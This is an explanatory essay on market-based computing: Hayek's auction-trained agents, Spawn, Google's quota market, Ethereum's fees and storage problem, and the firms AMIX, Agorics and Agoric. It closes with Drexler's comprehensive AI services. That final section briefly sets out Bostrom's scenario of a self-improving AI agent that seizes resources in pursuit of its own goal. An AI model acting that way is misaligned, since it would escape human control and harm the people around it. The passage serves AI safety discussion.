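| Task | Hayek | Other method |
|---|---|---|
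| Blocks, with a built-in count of correct blocks | Almost 90% of 200-block stacks | Neural network: up to 8 blocks |
| Blocks, without the count | Stacks of about 50 blocks | Neural network: 4 blocks |
| Rubik's cube | About half the cube | Genetic programming: no headway |
| Rush Hour | 15 of 40 puzzles over several runs | Genetic programming: none |

The neural network was given a substantially simpler version of the blocks task, in which it did not have to recognize when it had finished. It did worse on the full version. In Hayek, hundreds of agents acted in turn on the largest stacks. Some cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand specialized in adding correct ones, and a few declared the job done.

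These experiments strongly support the argument for a conserved currency. When agents could create money, sometimes because of a bug, they did so and stopped cooperating on the problems. When Baum and Durdanovic weakened property rights by picking auction winners partly at random, the system never solved stacks of more than six blocks. But the computer could check whether a solution was correct, and the reward depended on that, so the agents had no payer to deceive.

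Baum and Durdanovic also tested paying royalties to programs that create other programs. The creators learned something, since the system did 30% to 50% better than when the researchers replaced their creations with mutated agents. But the creators used so much computation that the system did no better overall than the simpler version. On Rubik's cube, all versions eventually stopped improving because the next useful piece of code was too long to find by chance.

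Kwee and his coauthors had trouble reproducing a later version of Hayek. It reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems when they gave it five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported, but it typically got stuck at five blocks when it had to find its own rules. They had changed some details, such as the size of the reward, but wrote that making Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version did learn to solve a tiny maze in which two places looked identical but required different moves. After about 1,000 attempts, it was using one bit of memory to tell them apart.

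In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues used second-price auctions instead. They proved that if every agent bids the true long-term value of its action, no agent can gain by bidding differently, and the system acts optimally. The proof does not guarantee that agents will learn to bid this way.

Chang and colleagues first had to stop their auction from creating money. If the two highest bids are 9 and 6, the previous owner receives 9 but the winner pays only 6, so 3 new units enter the system. They gave every agent a clone with the same valuations, which brings the two highest bids together. In a test where agents had to move right along a row of six positions, versions that still created money developed bubbles, and agents that moved left outbid those that moved right.

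The system with clones learned to straighten images of handwritten digits so that another program could read them, with about 93% success. It also adapted to a changed goal in a two-room maze faster than a single learner. These are small tasks, and every bidder was itself a neural network that learned by gradient training, the method behind today's strongest AI models.

### What the success of gradient training shows

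Gradient training usually adjusts one large network. After each attempt, the computer calculates how a slight change to each of the network's numbers would have affected the error, then adjusts them all to reduce it. This assigns credit to billions of numbers without negotiation. Minsky still stood by his objection in the late 1980s, and Miller and Drexler repeated it against neural networks. The success of large models shows that credit assignment was not the barrier all three thought it was, and that a system can learn on a very large scale without a market.

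Prices can do a similar calculation, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) show in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*. If an agent can turn one more unit of ore into two units of iron, which sell for 3 each, it should offer up to 6 for the ore. Working backward from the final customers' bids gives the same result as working backward through a neural network. But a gradient indicates which way to change every part, while Hayek has to try random changes and wait for the bad agents they produce to go broke. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this is inefficient and needs much more memory.

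The two methods have never been compared fairly, since Hayek's longest runs took about a week on one 450 MHz processor. Hayek even beat the neural networks of its day on blocks problems, so small experiments were a poor guide to what would work at scale. More computing power alone would not fix Hayek's search, because the chance of finding a useful piece of code falls steeply with its length. Language models might help because they can design new agents, and Miller and Drexler always wanted a market to combine design with evolution.

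Gradient training also requires someone who can inspect and adjust every part of the system. The owner of a single model can do this, but programs that belong to strangers and hide their internals cannot be trained together this way. There is therefore still a case for markets in open systems, although they would coordinate intelligent programs instead of creating them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose such a market, in which language models bid to add the next step to a chain of reasoning and each winner pays the previous one. They have not yet reported any experiments with it.

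## What happened when computing resources were given prices?

In learning systems such as Hayek, every agent belonged to the same researchers, and the money was only a way to train the agents. Three other systems put prices on real computing resources: the Spawn system, the Ethereum blockchain, and a market for quotas inside Google. They differ in how much their users trusted each other and in whether the money could buy anything besides computing resources.

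### Spawn's market for idle workstations

Spawn sold time on workstations their owners were not using. The main buyers were large simulations that repeat a random trial many times and average the results, so they can split the work among any number of machines.

Each idle machine ran a second-price sealed-bid auction. The winner had the machine to itself for one slice, typically 60 seconds, and if nobody else had bid, the slice was free. Spawn could not move or restart a task, so a running task could keep its machine by paying the going price for the next slice. If it couldn't pay, Spawn shut it down. Waldspurger and colleagues also tried auctions with open, rising bids, which gave about the same results but needed many more messages.

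System administrators negotiated each user's income, and users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. A user funded a simulation at a steady rate. Its top task divided the money among the tasks it started, and those tasks divided their shares further. A simulation therefore spread to more machines when time was cheap and shrank when it was expensive.

Running the market used about 10% of the machines' capacity, or 7.6% with 120-second slices. Prices were sensible even with only six machines. In one test, money entered at a total of $0.06 per second, so the price on each machine should have settled at $0.01 per second. It averaged $0.0098 and typically varied by 13%. In another, the price doubled within a few auctions after a new simulation arrived with as much money as the two already running combined. Faster machines, worth 1.4 times as much to the simulations, sold for about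 1.7 times as much.

Waldspurger and colleagues considered the market fair if each simulation's share of processor time matched its share of the money. In a simulated network of 64 machines, simulations funded in the ratio 3:2:1 received processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was looser on 36 machines with funding of 10:5:1, where the best-funded simulation had 62.5% of the money and received 68% of the processor time.

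Prices did not even out as well in larger networks. Each machine communicated with only four neighbors, so tasks could miss a bargain farther away. One way to measure this is to compare how much the different machines had earned:

| Machines | Time slices | Typical deviation from average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 13% |
| 36 | 30 | 18% |
| 64 | 50 | 25% |

Waldspurger and colleagues also tested steadily rising bids like those of the escalator auction. With three bids that rose by $3, $2 and $1 per auction, the price averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8. The bidders won slices in a ratio of 3.43:2:1 over a long run, but their shares were more erratic over short periods. Since the average price equaled the sum of the three rates, they planned to drop the auction from their next system and divide processor time in proportion to the rates.

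Spawn had no protection against users who forged money or cheated, and the researchers supplied all the programs in the experiments. The experiments therefore tested whether an auction could allocate machines, but not whether a market could coordinate people who didn't know or trust each other.

### Google's market for quotas

The paper by Stokely and colleagues is dated 2025, but its newest references are from 2008, and the auctions it describes took place at about that time. The auctions sold quotas, which are long-term rights to a certain amount of processor capacity, memory or disk space in a particular cluster of machines. The company gave its engineering teams budget dollars, and the teams could trade quotas with each other and with the company.

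A team entered the bundle it wanted and the most it would pay, and could list alternatives, such as the same bundle in another cluster. A program then simulated an ascending clock auction. It calculated what every team would request at the starting prices, raised the price of each resource in short supply, and repeated both steps at the new prices until no shortages remained. All winners paid the same price per unit of each resource.

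Bundles prevent a team from paying for half of what it needs, but they don't guarantee the best result. In the earlier example, a simulation will pay up to 10 units for a processor and a block of memory together, and a search program will pay up to 7 for either one. Both prices start at 3. At each step, the search program requests the cheaper resource, the simulation requests both, and the price of the resource they both want rises by 1. When the prices reach 6 and 5, the pair costs 11, so the simulation drops out. The search program gets the memory for 5, and the processor goes unsold. This result is worth 7 units, while giving the pair to the simulation would have been worth 10. Stokely and colleagues accepted this limitation because their method was fast, taking a few minutes with about 100 bidders and 100 resources.

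Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell were in crowded ones, partly because Google set higher starting prices in fuller clusters. Some large teams sold their quotas in expensive clusters and moved, while others paid a big premium to keep growing where they were, because moving would have meant reworking their software. Google learned from these choices which teams could move easily, something its managers would have had to guess without prices.

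Teams also learned to bid close to the market price. Over three successive auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. The share of trades that went through rose from 59% to 88%, then fell to 50%. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, so Google designed a budgeting process to discourage hoarding.

Google wanted engineers to respond to the prices by making changes such as redesigning a program to use more memory and less processor time, or preparing it to run in another cluster. Engineers can't make those changes in response to a price that lasts a few milliseconds, so Google left moment-to-moment scheduling to ordinary software.

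Organizations that own all their machines have usually set quotas without a market. With a quota, a team knows in advance what it can use and doesn't have to put a value on every job. A market also needs systems for accounting, billing and contracts. According to Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, the research on computer pricing in the late 1960s ended for similar reasons: the schemes were complex for what they achieved, and most shared computers had a single owner and cooperative users. Quotas set by hand become harder to manage as an organization grows, which is why Google tried selling them.

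### Obstacles to using markets

In 2005, when Shneidman and colleagues were writing, researchers at many institutions shared networks such as PlanetLab, where demand was many times capacity. No single owner could settle their disputes, so a market looked more useful than it had in the 1960s.

*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, from the same year, simulates ten users sharing a processor, where a task that misses its deadline is worth nothing. If users honestly give their important tasks more weight, the processor produces a lot of value even under heavy load. If they all ask for the maximum weight, the value drops to zero once the processor is overloaded, because it divides its time among tasks that all finish late. When each user instead has an income of one credit per second to spend, selfish users do about as well as honest ones.

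The simulated users knew exactly what their tasks were worth and how much processor time they needed. Shneidman and colleagues doubted that real users would know either. A program's needs can vary greatly with its input, and a researcher may have no idea what four hours of processor time is worth a week before a conference deadline. Sellers have difficulties too, since memory is useless without some processor time. People who share a system must also agree on what the market is for. They may want to help users with small experiments, for example, even if other users value the machine more.

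Shneidman and colleagues were especially skeptical of invented currencies. Heavy users run out of money and can do nothing. Other users hoard it or leave, which reduces the amount in circulation, and newcomers arrive with a starting grant that pushes prices up. They suggested using real money, which would also give people a reason to contribute machines. They expected researchers to resent losing a machine to somebody richer, but pointed out that research grants may already have this effect.

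*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* takes the opposite view, that credits are useful even when nobody can exchange them for anything else. Spawn and Google's market support this, since both produced meaningful prices with money that an administrator handed out, though somebody had to decide how much each user received.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum's users pay for computation in ether, a currency that people buy and sell for dollars, and no administrator decides how much money they have. Anyone can add a program to the network, and programs written by strangers call each other and hold each other's money. The computers that check the network's work all repeat the same computations, so adding more computers does not increase capacity.

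Users buy gas, a unit that covers both computation and storage. A simple transfer of money takes 21,000 units. The network groups transactions into blocks. In 2021, it replaced its first-price auction with a base fee, a minimum price per unit of gas that it calculates from how full the previous block was. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, gives the rule:

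new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target)

Suppose the target is 30 million units of gas, a block can hold twice that, and the base fee is 100 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). If a block uses 45 million units, it is 50% over the target, so the next block's base fee is 100 × (1 + 1/8 × 0.5) = 106.25 gwei. A completely full block would raise the fee to 112.5 gwei, and an empty one would lower it to 87.5. Twenty full blocks in a row would raise the fee to about ten times its starting level.

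Ethereum users set the most they will pay and include a tip for whoever produces the block. For example, someone who offers up to 200 gwei with a tip of 4 pays 104 when the base fee is 100. Someone who can wait may offer only 80, and the transaction stays pending until the base fee falls. When demand rises suddenly, users bid against each other through tips, which makes the system a first-price auction again.

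This design avoids the problem of a dishonest auctioneer. The base fee depends only on earlier blocks, so adding fake transactions to a block cannot raise the fee in that block. The network also destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer. Otherwise the producer could secretly refund part of it to favored users and run a private auction. Roughgarden expected the rule to make bidding easier but not to lower average fees much, because no pricing rule can make up for a lack of capacity.

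### Paying once for permanent storage

Ethereum charges for storage in a way that Drexler and Miller had warned against. A user pays once to add data to the network's state, the current record of all accounts, programs and their data, and that data must then stay in every full copy of the state indefinitely. Ng and Pérez (2025) reported in *The Future of Ethereum's State* that about 80% of the state had gone untouched for more than a year. The people who run the computers pay to store the data, and the user who added it faces no further charge that might prompt them to delete it.

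*EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state took up about 390 GiB on a typical node in January 2026. After the network doubled the amount of gas allowed in a block, the data added each day roughly tripled, from 105 to 326 MiB. At that rate, the state would reach 650 GiB, the size at which nodes start to slow down, in a little over two years. If the limit rose to 200 million units of gas, more than three times its level at the time, the state could reach that size in about eight months.

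Ethereum's developers considered charging rent for stored data before the network opened. In *What If Ethereum Lived on a Treap?* (2014), Buterin discussed blockchains that would charge it. Developers rejected an early scheme because it would have upset people's expectations, according to a later rent proposal on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site. Designers at RSK, another blockchain, found that collecting rent on small amounts of data could cost more than the rent itself (*Blockchain State Storage Rent Revised*, 2018).

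Eviction is also riskier when many people depend on one program. A token program, for instance, may hold the record of what thousands of users own. In the discussion of *Ethereum State rent for Eth 1.x pre-EIP document*, one participant pointed out that users might not learn that such a program had run out of rent until their tokens were gone. Another described an attack in which someone sends tiny amounts of a token to many new addresses. The attacker pays once, but each new balance adds to the program's rent forever. In the 1988 design, the program could have charged its clients retainer fees to cover the added rent, but Ethereum's programs were not written to collect them.

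Instead of paying rent, a user could deposit some ether for as long as their data stays in storage. If ether can earn 3% a year elsewhere, a deposit of 100 units costs the user 3 units a year in lost earnings, just as rent would. A commenter on *A simple and principled way to compute rent fees* argued that rent would work out much the same as a deposit, because services would invest people's ether and pay their rent from the earnings. A deposit avoids regular bills, but it never runs out, so forgotten data would stay in storage.

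**Expiry.** Ng and Pérez described ways to move old data out of the active state without charging anyone. The network could mark individual items as inactive, or start a fresh state each year and freeze the old one. Users could bring data back by proving that it had existed. Expiry would then delay access to data instead of destroying it, as long as somebody kept a copy, as with the archives that Drexler and Miller preferred to deletion. *State Expiry* raises the question of who would host the expired data. New kinds of proof will let a computer check blocks without storing the state, and *The Future of State, Part 2* concludes that storing all of it will then make no economic sense without payment. As of December 2025, Ng and Pérez still presented expiry as a proposal.

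Developers have chosen to raise the one-time price. *The case for EIP-8032 in Glamsterdam*, which argues for another such charge, says this is simpler than rent and does not break existing programs. Silva and colleagues would set a uniform price of 1,530 units of gas for each new byte:

| New data | Current gas | Proposed gas |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of program code | 200 | 1,530 |
| One storage slot | 20,000 | 97,920 |
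| One account | 25,000 | 183,600 |

*EIP-8037* aims to keep storage growth to about 120 GiB a year, close to the current rate, while blocks grow to 150 million units of gas. But a participant in the proposal's discussion warned that nobody knows how strongly users will respond to the higher price. Storage also won't have its own market price, because blocks will count gas for storage and computation separately but use the larger total to set a single base fee for both. Higher demand for computation could therefore make storage more expensive even if demand for storage hadn't risen.

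Even this change has been difficult. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that developers replayed past transactions at the new prices and found a small number of programs that might break, most of which needed only a higher gas limit. Concern about existing programs then delayed a trial of the upgrade on Hoodi, one of Ethereum's test networks. Chowdhary's *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the trial would go ahead with the new prices unchanged, but that there was no date for introducing them on the main network. Buterin has also proposed new forms of state, but Bankless' *Tokens in Ethereum's Next State Era* describes state as "still in search of a breakthrough".

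### When prices were necessary

All three markets worked only when resources were scarce. A time slice on Spawn was free when only one task bid for it, and Google's teams had little reason to move to another cluster unless their own was crowded.

Prices can work among users who trust each other and spend invented money, but they are much harder to do without when users distrust each other and the money is real. Google could have kept setting quotas, and Spawn's designers found that they could replace the auction with a simple sharing rule. Both options require someone to decide what each user should get, and Ethereum has nobody to do this. Equal shares would fail there because one person can open any number of accounts. Invented money would fail for the same reason if every new account came with a grant. Charging real money avoids the problem because using a thousand accounts costs as much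 as doing the same work from one.

Despite these conditions, Ethereum still does not charge rent for storage. Google could change its prices because it owned the clusters. Ethereum's users have already paid for permanent storage, and changing the rules needs broad support from people who rely on that permanence.

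## What became of the companies that took up the idea?

Three companies with close ties to Miller and Drexler tried to build businesses on agoric ideas: the American Information Exchange (AMIX), Agorics Inc. and Agoric. Dean Tribble, a programmer who began collaborating with Miller in the late 1980s, helped design AMIX's contracts, founded Agorics and is now chief executive of Agoric.

### AMIX: an online market for answers

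Phil Salin, who had introduced Miller and Drexler to Hayek's ideas, founded AMIX in 1984 so that strangers could sell each other what they knew over a network. He expected companies to shrink as a result, as Coase's theory of the firm would suggest, because they could buy expertise when they needed it instead of employing people who had it.

In June 1988, Autodesk, the company behind the design program AutoCAD, invested in AMIX and began paying for its development. A year later the software was behind schedule, and some of Autodesk's managers had doubts. In the memo *Understanding AMIX*, Walker (1989), one of Autodesk's founders, tried to persuade them to continue. The newspapers, journals, newsletters and online services he read in a typical week kept him informed but seldom helped when he had a deadline. "I do not need information, I need answers," he wrote. Somebody probably had the answer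 but had no market in which to sell it.

Walker pointed out that exchanges had spread from grain and cotton to livestock, and then to currencies and stock indexes. He thought information would be next. When managers wondered how big the market was, he replied that there had been no market for fast copies on plain paper until Xerox showed they were possible. He added that people could have asked the founder of Federal Express why anyone would need it when first-class mail existed.

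The comparison with grain has a weakness. An exchange can set one price for wheat because one bushel is much like another, but a report on network cables is no substitute for a report on printers, so although AMIX could bring buyers and sellers together, it could not produce a going rate for information. Xerox and Federal Express are also examples chosen from companies that succeeded. Walker did accept that AMIX might fail because of its technology, marketing or timing, and that finishing the software would only give it a chance.

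### How people traded on AMIX

In *AMIX Introduction*, Whitaker (1992) passed on the company's own description of the service to several mailing lists. Customers installed a program on a PC and connected to AMIX's computers by modem. Sellers uploaded documents, source code or finished software and set a price between $1 and $500. Buyers could browse and compare the listings before paying. People could also list themselves as consultants and answer questions under contracts worth up to $2,000.

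Opening an AMIX account cost $50, and a monthly charge of $5 or $10 began after the first year. Connection cost $3 an hour at first, plus $1 for every 100 kilobytes transferred. With the modem AMIX recommended, downloading 100 kilobytes took about seven minutes and cost about $1.35. Downloading one of the cheapest documents could cost more than the document itself.

AMIX charged the seller a fee of 40% on the first $50 of a sale, 25% on the next $50, 15% on the next $400 and 10% on the rest. The fee came to 30% of the price only on a sale of about $117, though some accounts give 30% as a flat rate.

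| Price | AMIX's fee | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.00 | 40% |
| $100 | $32.50 | 32.5% |
| $500 | $92.50 | 18.5% |
| $2,000 | $242.50 | 12.1% |

In *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets*, Chip Morningstar (2020), who led the engineering team, uses the purchase of a $500 blog post as an example of how AMIX handled contracts. The buyer pays half on agreement and half on delivery, which is due by the end of the month. A computer can make the first payment as soon as both sides agree, check whether the post arrived on time, and release the rest. It cannot judge whether the post is what the buyer asked for, so AMIX left that to the customers. AMIX kept a record of the negotiation and the delivered work, which it could send to an arbitrator if the buyer and seller disagreed. The contract might also allow for a partial payment or a certain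 number of revisions.

AMIX calculated its fee on each payment as if it were a separate sale. Under the 1992 rates, the post's writer would have paid $110 in fees on the safer arrangement of two $250 payments, compared with $92.50 on a single $500 payment.

Information is also hard to sell because a buyer who has read a whole report has no need to buy it. AMIX showed buyers reviews by earlier customers and the seller's record of disputes, much like the positive reputation system that Miller and Drexler had proposed. Morningstar describes AMIX as possibly the first smart-contracting system, built several years before Szabo coined the term "smart contract", and as one of the influences on Szabo.

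Only people traded on AMIX. Programs, including components written in Smalltalk and C++, were among the goods for sale, but they had no accounts of their own. AMIX also did not adopt the 1988 idea of charging per use. Its customers bought copies, which they could pass on to others, a drawback Miller and Drexler had seen in selling knowledge directly. Like the agoric proposal, AMIX used a computer to enforce agreements between strangers and reflected the belief that a market would find knowledge that no publisher could.

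### Why AMIX failed

Salin died of cancer in December 1991, just before AMIX began signing up its first sellers. The service opened to the public in mid-1992. On August 20, Autodesk, which had been funding both AMIX and Xanadu, announced that it would give up its shares in the two companies and would end its ties with them after 30 days. Autodesk had new managers, and its chief executive, Carol Bartz, wrote to employees that neither company fitted its core business of design software (Autodesk, *Farewell, Xanadu*, 1992). AMIX said that several investors were interested, but it cut staff within weeks, never found enough new money, and closed.

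AMIX failed when it did because it lost Autodesk's backing. It had been in development for four years but open to the public only briefly, so its first customers had hardly begun to trade. Bartz did not blame poor sales for the closure, which is weak evidence about whether people wanted such a market.

Bad timing better explains why nobody took Autodesk's place. A new customer in 1992 needed a fairly fast PC, a modem, special software and $50 before seeing any listings. The internet could not help much because its rules still restricted commercial traffic, so AMIX had to find its own users. Whitaker forwarded the announcement to people including Tim Berners-Lee, whose World Wide Web would soon remove most of these obstacles. In 1993, Walker negotiated to invest in a relaunch over the internet but broke off the talks because of a tax dispute with California.

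These costs made another problem worse. Sellers would not upload much until there were buyers, and buyers would not pay $50 to browse a market with little for sale. AMIX tried to solve this by admitting sellers first and waiving their monthly fees, but it still needed a lot of trade to support itself. At $32.50 for each $100 sale, it would have needed almost 31,000 such sales to bring in $1 million.

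If bad timing had been AMIX's only obstacle, the web should have produced more direct successors to its market for small consulting contracts. Morningstar wrote in 2020 that few services let people do business with each other electronically, and that most online sellers still dealt with customers through their own websites. He saw something of AMIX in eBay, Etsy, Kickstarter and Patreon, but he thought AMIX had offered contractual guarantees that ordinary online retail lacked. It is harder to tell how much Salin's death mattered. He was the founder and had thought about such markets the longest, but Autodesk's new managers would probably have wanted to get out of AMIX anyway.

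### Agorics Inc. and the Digital Silk Road

Agorics Inc. worked on the foundations of computational markets in the 1990s. Tribble, its founder and chief technology officer, worked there with Norm Hardy, who had created KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system.

They and their colleagues developed Joule, a language for programs that run on many machines at once. Joule programs act by sending messages and can contact each other only through capabilities. A language like this gives strangers' programs a basis for trading, but it does not provide the trading itself. Miller drew heavily on Joule when he designed the language E.

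Hardy and Tribble (1993), in *The Digital Silk Road*, proposed a way to pay for carrying data across a network. Networks send data in small units called packets, and having a bank confirm every payment, as in the 1988 design, would cost more than delivering a packet. Hardy and Tribble wanted money that was built into the network's own protocols, had very low transaction costs, and needed only limited trust and no central bank.

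Their solution was for each machine to keep accounts only with its neighbors. Suppose a company's router sends packets through a local carrier, which hands them to a long-distance carrier. The company owes the local carrier 3 units per thousand packets, and the local carrier owes the long-distance carrier 2. After 100,000 packets, the company owes 300 units and the local carrier owes 200, so the local carrier has earned 100. The long-distance carrier never deals with the company and doesn't need to know it exists. Traffic in the other direction reduces the debts. If the company also carries packets worth 250 units for the local carrier, it owes only 50.

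Each pair of neighbors agrees on a credit limit, and whoever reaches it has to settle in another form of money. If the limit is 300 and the company disappears without paying, the local carrier loses at most 300. In the Epicenter podcast interview that Agoric republished, Miller called this system "hyper-decentralized" and said the neighbors could settle in any of several competing currencies. The design did not specify how to make those currencies secure.

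Ian Grigg (2004), in *The Digital Silk Road*, a commentary on the proposal, called it an interesting thought experiment but believed it assumed honest behavior and an absence of competition. The internet had developed differently, with large companies that owned thousands of routers, did not charge themselves for traffic between them, and charged customers flat fees. Grigg saw this as an example of the savings that Coase had attributed to firms. When a reader replied that computing had become thousands of times cheaper since the proposal, Grigg answered that speed had never been the obstacle, since by 1996 he and his colleagues were running payment systems on old 12 MHz machines that could have handled the accounting.

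His answer damages the 1988 argument more than a technical failure would have. Miller and Drexler expected markets to spread as the overhead of accounting fell relative to the value of what programs traded. For network traffic, that overhead was already low enough, but carriers and their customers still preferred flat fees. Another reader, Zooko, wrote that the file-sharing system Mojo Nation had adopted one part of the design, its accounts between pairs of neighbors.

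Agorics found its customers in other lines of business. According to Agoric's *Who We Are*, Tribble designed an information system there for the active traders of the stockbroker Charles Schwab, and an electronic contract system called WebMart for Sun Microsystems' research laboratories. The Schwab work used the company's skill in building secure distributed software, but it did not create a market among programs, because the traders were people buying and selling shares. Microsoft later acquired Agorics.

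### Agoric: contracts in JavaScript

Miller and Tribble started Agoric in 2018, with the engineer Brian Warner and the economist Bill Tulloh. This time they could build on blockchains. Miller credits Jorge Lopez, who had studied both blockchains and the old agoric papers, with showing him that the two fitted together. Agoric would link blockchains, company computers and private machines and let programs on all of them make contracts with each other.

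Miller thought smart contracts had stayed out of the mainstream economy because they were too difficult and dangerous for most programmers. So Agoric used JavaScript, the usual language of web pages, which more than 20 million programmers already knew. Miller had joined the JavaScript standards committee in 2007 to add the features needed for secure programming.

Agoric uses two restricted forms of the language:

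- **SES** includes almost all of JavaScript but confines a program to the capabilities it receives. Someone could run a stranger's pricing formula in SES, for example, and give it today's prices but no way to reach the money.
- **Jessie** is a much smaller part of SES for programmers who want to be sure that their own code means what they think it means. It omits JavaScript's confusing features, such as a test for equality by which the number 0 equals both an empty piece of text and the text "0", although those two texts do not equal each other.

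Agoric also treats a place in a contract as property that can be sold. Suppose Ann pays for the right to buy 100 tokens at $2 each within a month, and the price rises to $3. Her right is now worth $100. Because Agoric's contracts represent all such rights in a standard form, she can sell hers through the same auction contract that others use to sell tokens. Miller and Drexler had wanted objects to trade rights to future time slices, and Agoric's standard form is a general way to represent such rights.

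Agoric's escrow software, Zoe, protects traders from faulty or dishonest contracts. Each trader states what they will give and the least they want in return, and Zoe holds what they offer. Suppose Ann offers 100 units for two tickets, and Bob offers two tickets for at least 90 units. The contract proposes a price of 95, which gives Ann the tickets and 5 units back. Before anything moves, Zoe checks that the proposal neither creates nor destroys goods, and that each trader gets either what they asked for or a full refund. If a bug in the contract would leave Ann with one ticket and 5 units, Zoe rejects the proposal.

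The escrow uses software to do a job that AMIX had partly left to arbitrators, but it works only for goods that a computer can count. It cannot check whether the tickets are for a good concert or whether 100 units was a foolish offer. A contract can still give Ann a poor price within her limit.

### From a platform to a product

The first phase of Agoric's main network opened with more than 100 validators, the computers that check a blockchain's transactions, according to Digital Money Box's *Agoric mainnet now live with 100+ validators to build JavaScript smart contracts*. Validators put up the network's own token, BLD, as security. Agoric later added a second token, IST, which was meant to keep a steady value and be used to pay the network's fees.

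By 2025, Agoric had stopped counting on outside programmers to fill the network with contracts, as it had originally planned. It ended IST that July, citing changes in demand for such tokens. In a discussion about paying fees in BLD instead, one user said that hardly anybody had chosen to pay them in IST, and that only applications with paying users would help. Someone who was apparently on Agoric's staff replied on its forum that the company was "very much not expecting developers to come and build" there for the time being and would concentrate on its own application.

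That application is Ymax, which Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted* presents as a command center for managing money across several blockchains. A user gives one instruction, and Ymax carries out the separate transfers and deposits. It began with stablecoins, tokens tied to ordinary currencies. MyToken published an announcement that Ymax would subsidize its early users' Ethereum fees, so they did not pay the full price of the computation they caused.

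Agoric's *Public Comment Request* (2025) contains the part of its plans closest to the 1988 papers. On most blockchains, the user pays for everything a contract does. Under this proposal, the user pays only a small "postage" fee to deliver a message, and the contract pays for its own execution and storage from an account it must fund in advance. Anyone can add money to the account, much as clients in the 1988 design could keep a consultant alive with retainer fees. If the account runs out of money, the contract can keep working locally for a short time and go into debt, but its requests to other blockchains pause. The contract must also put up a bond, which it may lose if it does not repay the debt.

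Token holders would set the prices by vote rather than by auction, although Agoric expected the prices to become more market-driven as data accumulated. Miller had announced years earlier that the company planned to use the escalator auction to schedule work on its blockchain, but the December 2025 proposal does not include that auction.

The same document shows how Agoric hoped to earn money. An instruction to deposit funds with Aave, a lending service on other blockchains, cost less than a cent to process on Agoric but about 18 cents to carry out there. A 10% commission on those 18 cents would bring in 1.8 cents, more than Agoric's own processing fee. A commenter objected that this would do little to support BLD. Contracts would buy the token to pay the 18 cents, but the system would immediately exchange it for the currency the other blockchain required. By that reasoning, only the commission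 and the small local fees would create lasting demand. Another commenter complained that after six months of waiting there were still no figures for how many tokens the plan would create or destroy.

Agoric was still operating in 2026. It had a staff of about 20, and according to its forum, the network's developers were preparing another upgrade in May. The network's token, BLD, was worth little. TokenRadar listed it at $0.004 in April 2026. FX Empire ranked it about 2,000th among cryptocurrencies and put the total value of the tokens in circulation at about $3.5 million, at a price of half a cent. Token prices are a poor measure of the technology because they depend on fashion as well as use. But the low price and the decision to stop waiting for outside developers together suggest that few people were paying to run contracts on Agoric.

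### What the companies sold

AMIX sold people a place to trade. Agorics sold its skill in building secure systems to a stockbroker and a research laboratory. Agoric offered programmers a secure language and contracts before turning to an investment product. None of the three companies sold a general market in which programs buy processor time, storage and services from each other.

A new company needs customers who can pay it now, and those customers were people and businesses. A market among programs would have needed many independent programs with budgets of their own before it was worth joining, a harder version of AMIX's problem of having too little for sale. The three histories are therefore weak evidence about whether programs could trade well, and better evidence about demand. Over more than thirty years, some of the people who believed most in the idea found buyers for parts of its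 foundation but never got as far as offering the market itself.

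## How much of the proposal survives in comprehensive AI services?

While Miller worked on secure languages and smart contracts, Drexler studied what advanced AI would look like and how people could use it safely. Between 2016 and 2018 he shared a series of online documents that became *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He called his model comprehensive AI services, and expected advanced AI to be a growing set of task-focused services, not one unified agent. In *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander welcomed the report, though he found that its claims all began to sound the same.

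Drexler was arguing against a scenario that his colleague, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had described in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that scenario, one AI system improves its own design, becomes far more capable than people and pursues a goal of its own. Writers on AI safety call such a system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. Even a harmless-sounding goal could make it dangerous. Around 1990, Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a machine built to play the best possible chess might try to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

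### From automated research to general intelligence

Drexler wanted to show that people could have the abilities of such a machine without building it. His argument has five steps:

1. Advances in AI will let machines take over more and more human tasks.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing training methods and building benchmarks, so machines will take those over too.
3. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Research can therefore speed itself up without any one program rewriting itself.
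4. Automated research can produce new services on request. A set of services that includes the service of building services can eventually cover any task.
5. A self-improving agent with its own long-term goals would add little that people need, so they have little reason to risk building one.

The fourth step redefines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, an ability that many systems can provide together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk about the same ideas, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. The model includes agents as products that perform particular services.

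The model also depends on separating learning from competence. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but AI developers can train a system and then release fixed copies. Drexler's example was self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central developer. Suppose a skill takes a million hours of driving to learn, and each car drives two hours a day. One car would need almost 1,400 years, while 100,000 cars could collect the experience in five days. The developer can then test the improved software before sending it to every car.

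A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. The task can be limited even when it requires wide knowledge. A translator may need to understand chemistry, history and sports, but its task ends with the translated sentence. Seizing more computers would waste time without improving that sentence. Drexler concluded that training a system hard for a limited task makes it safer, because unneeded abilities cost money and developers will remove them. He compared such a system to a race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers.

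### Getting honest answers from untrusted systems

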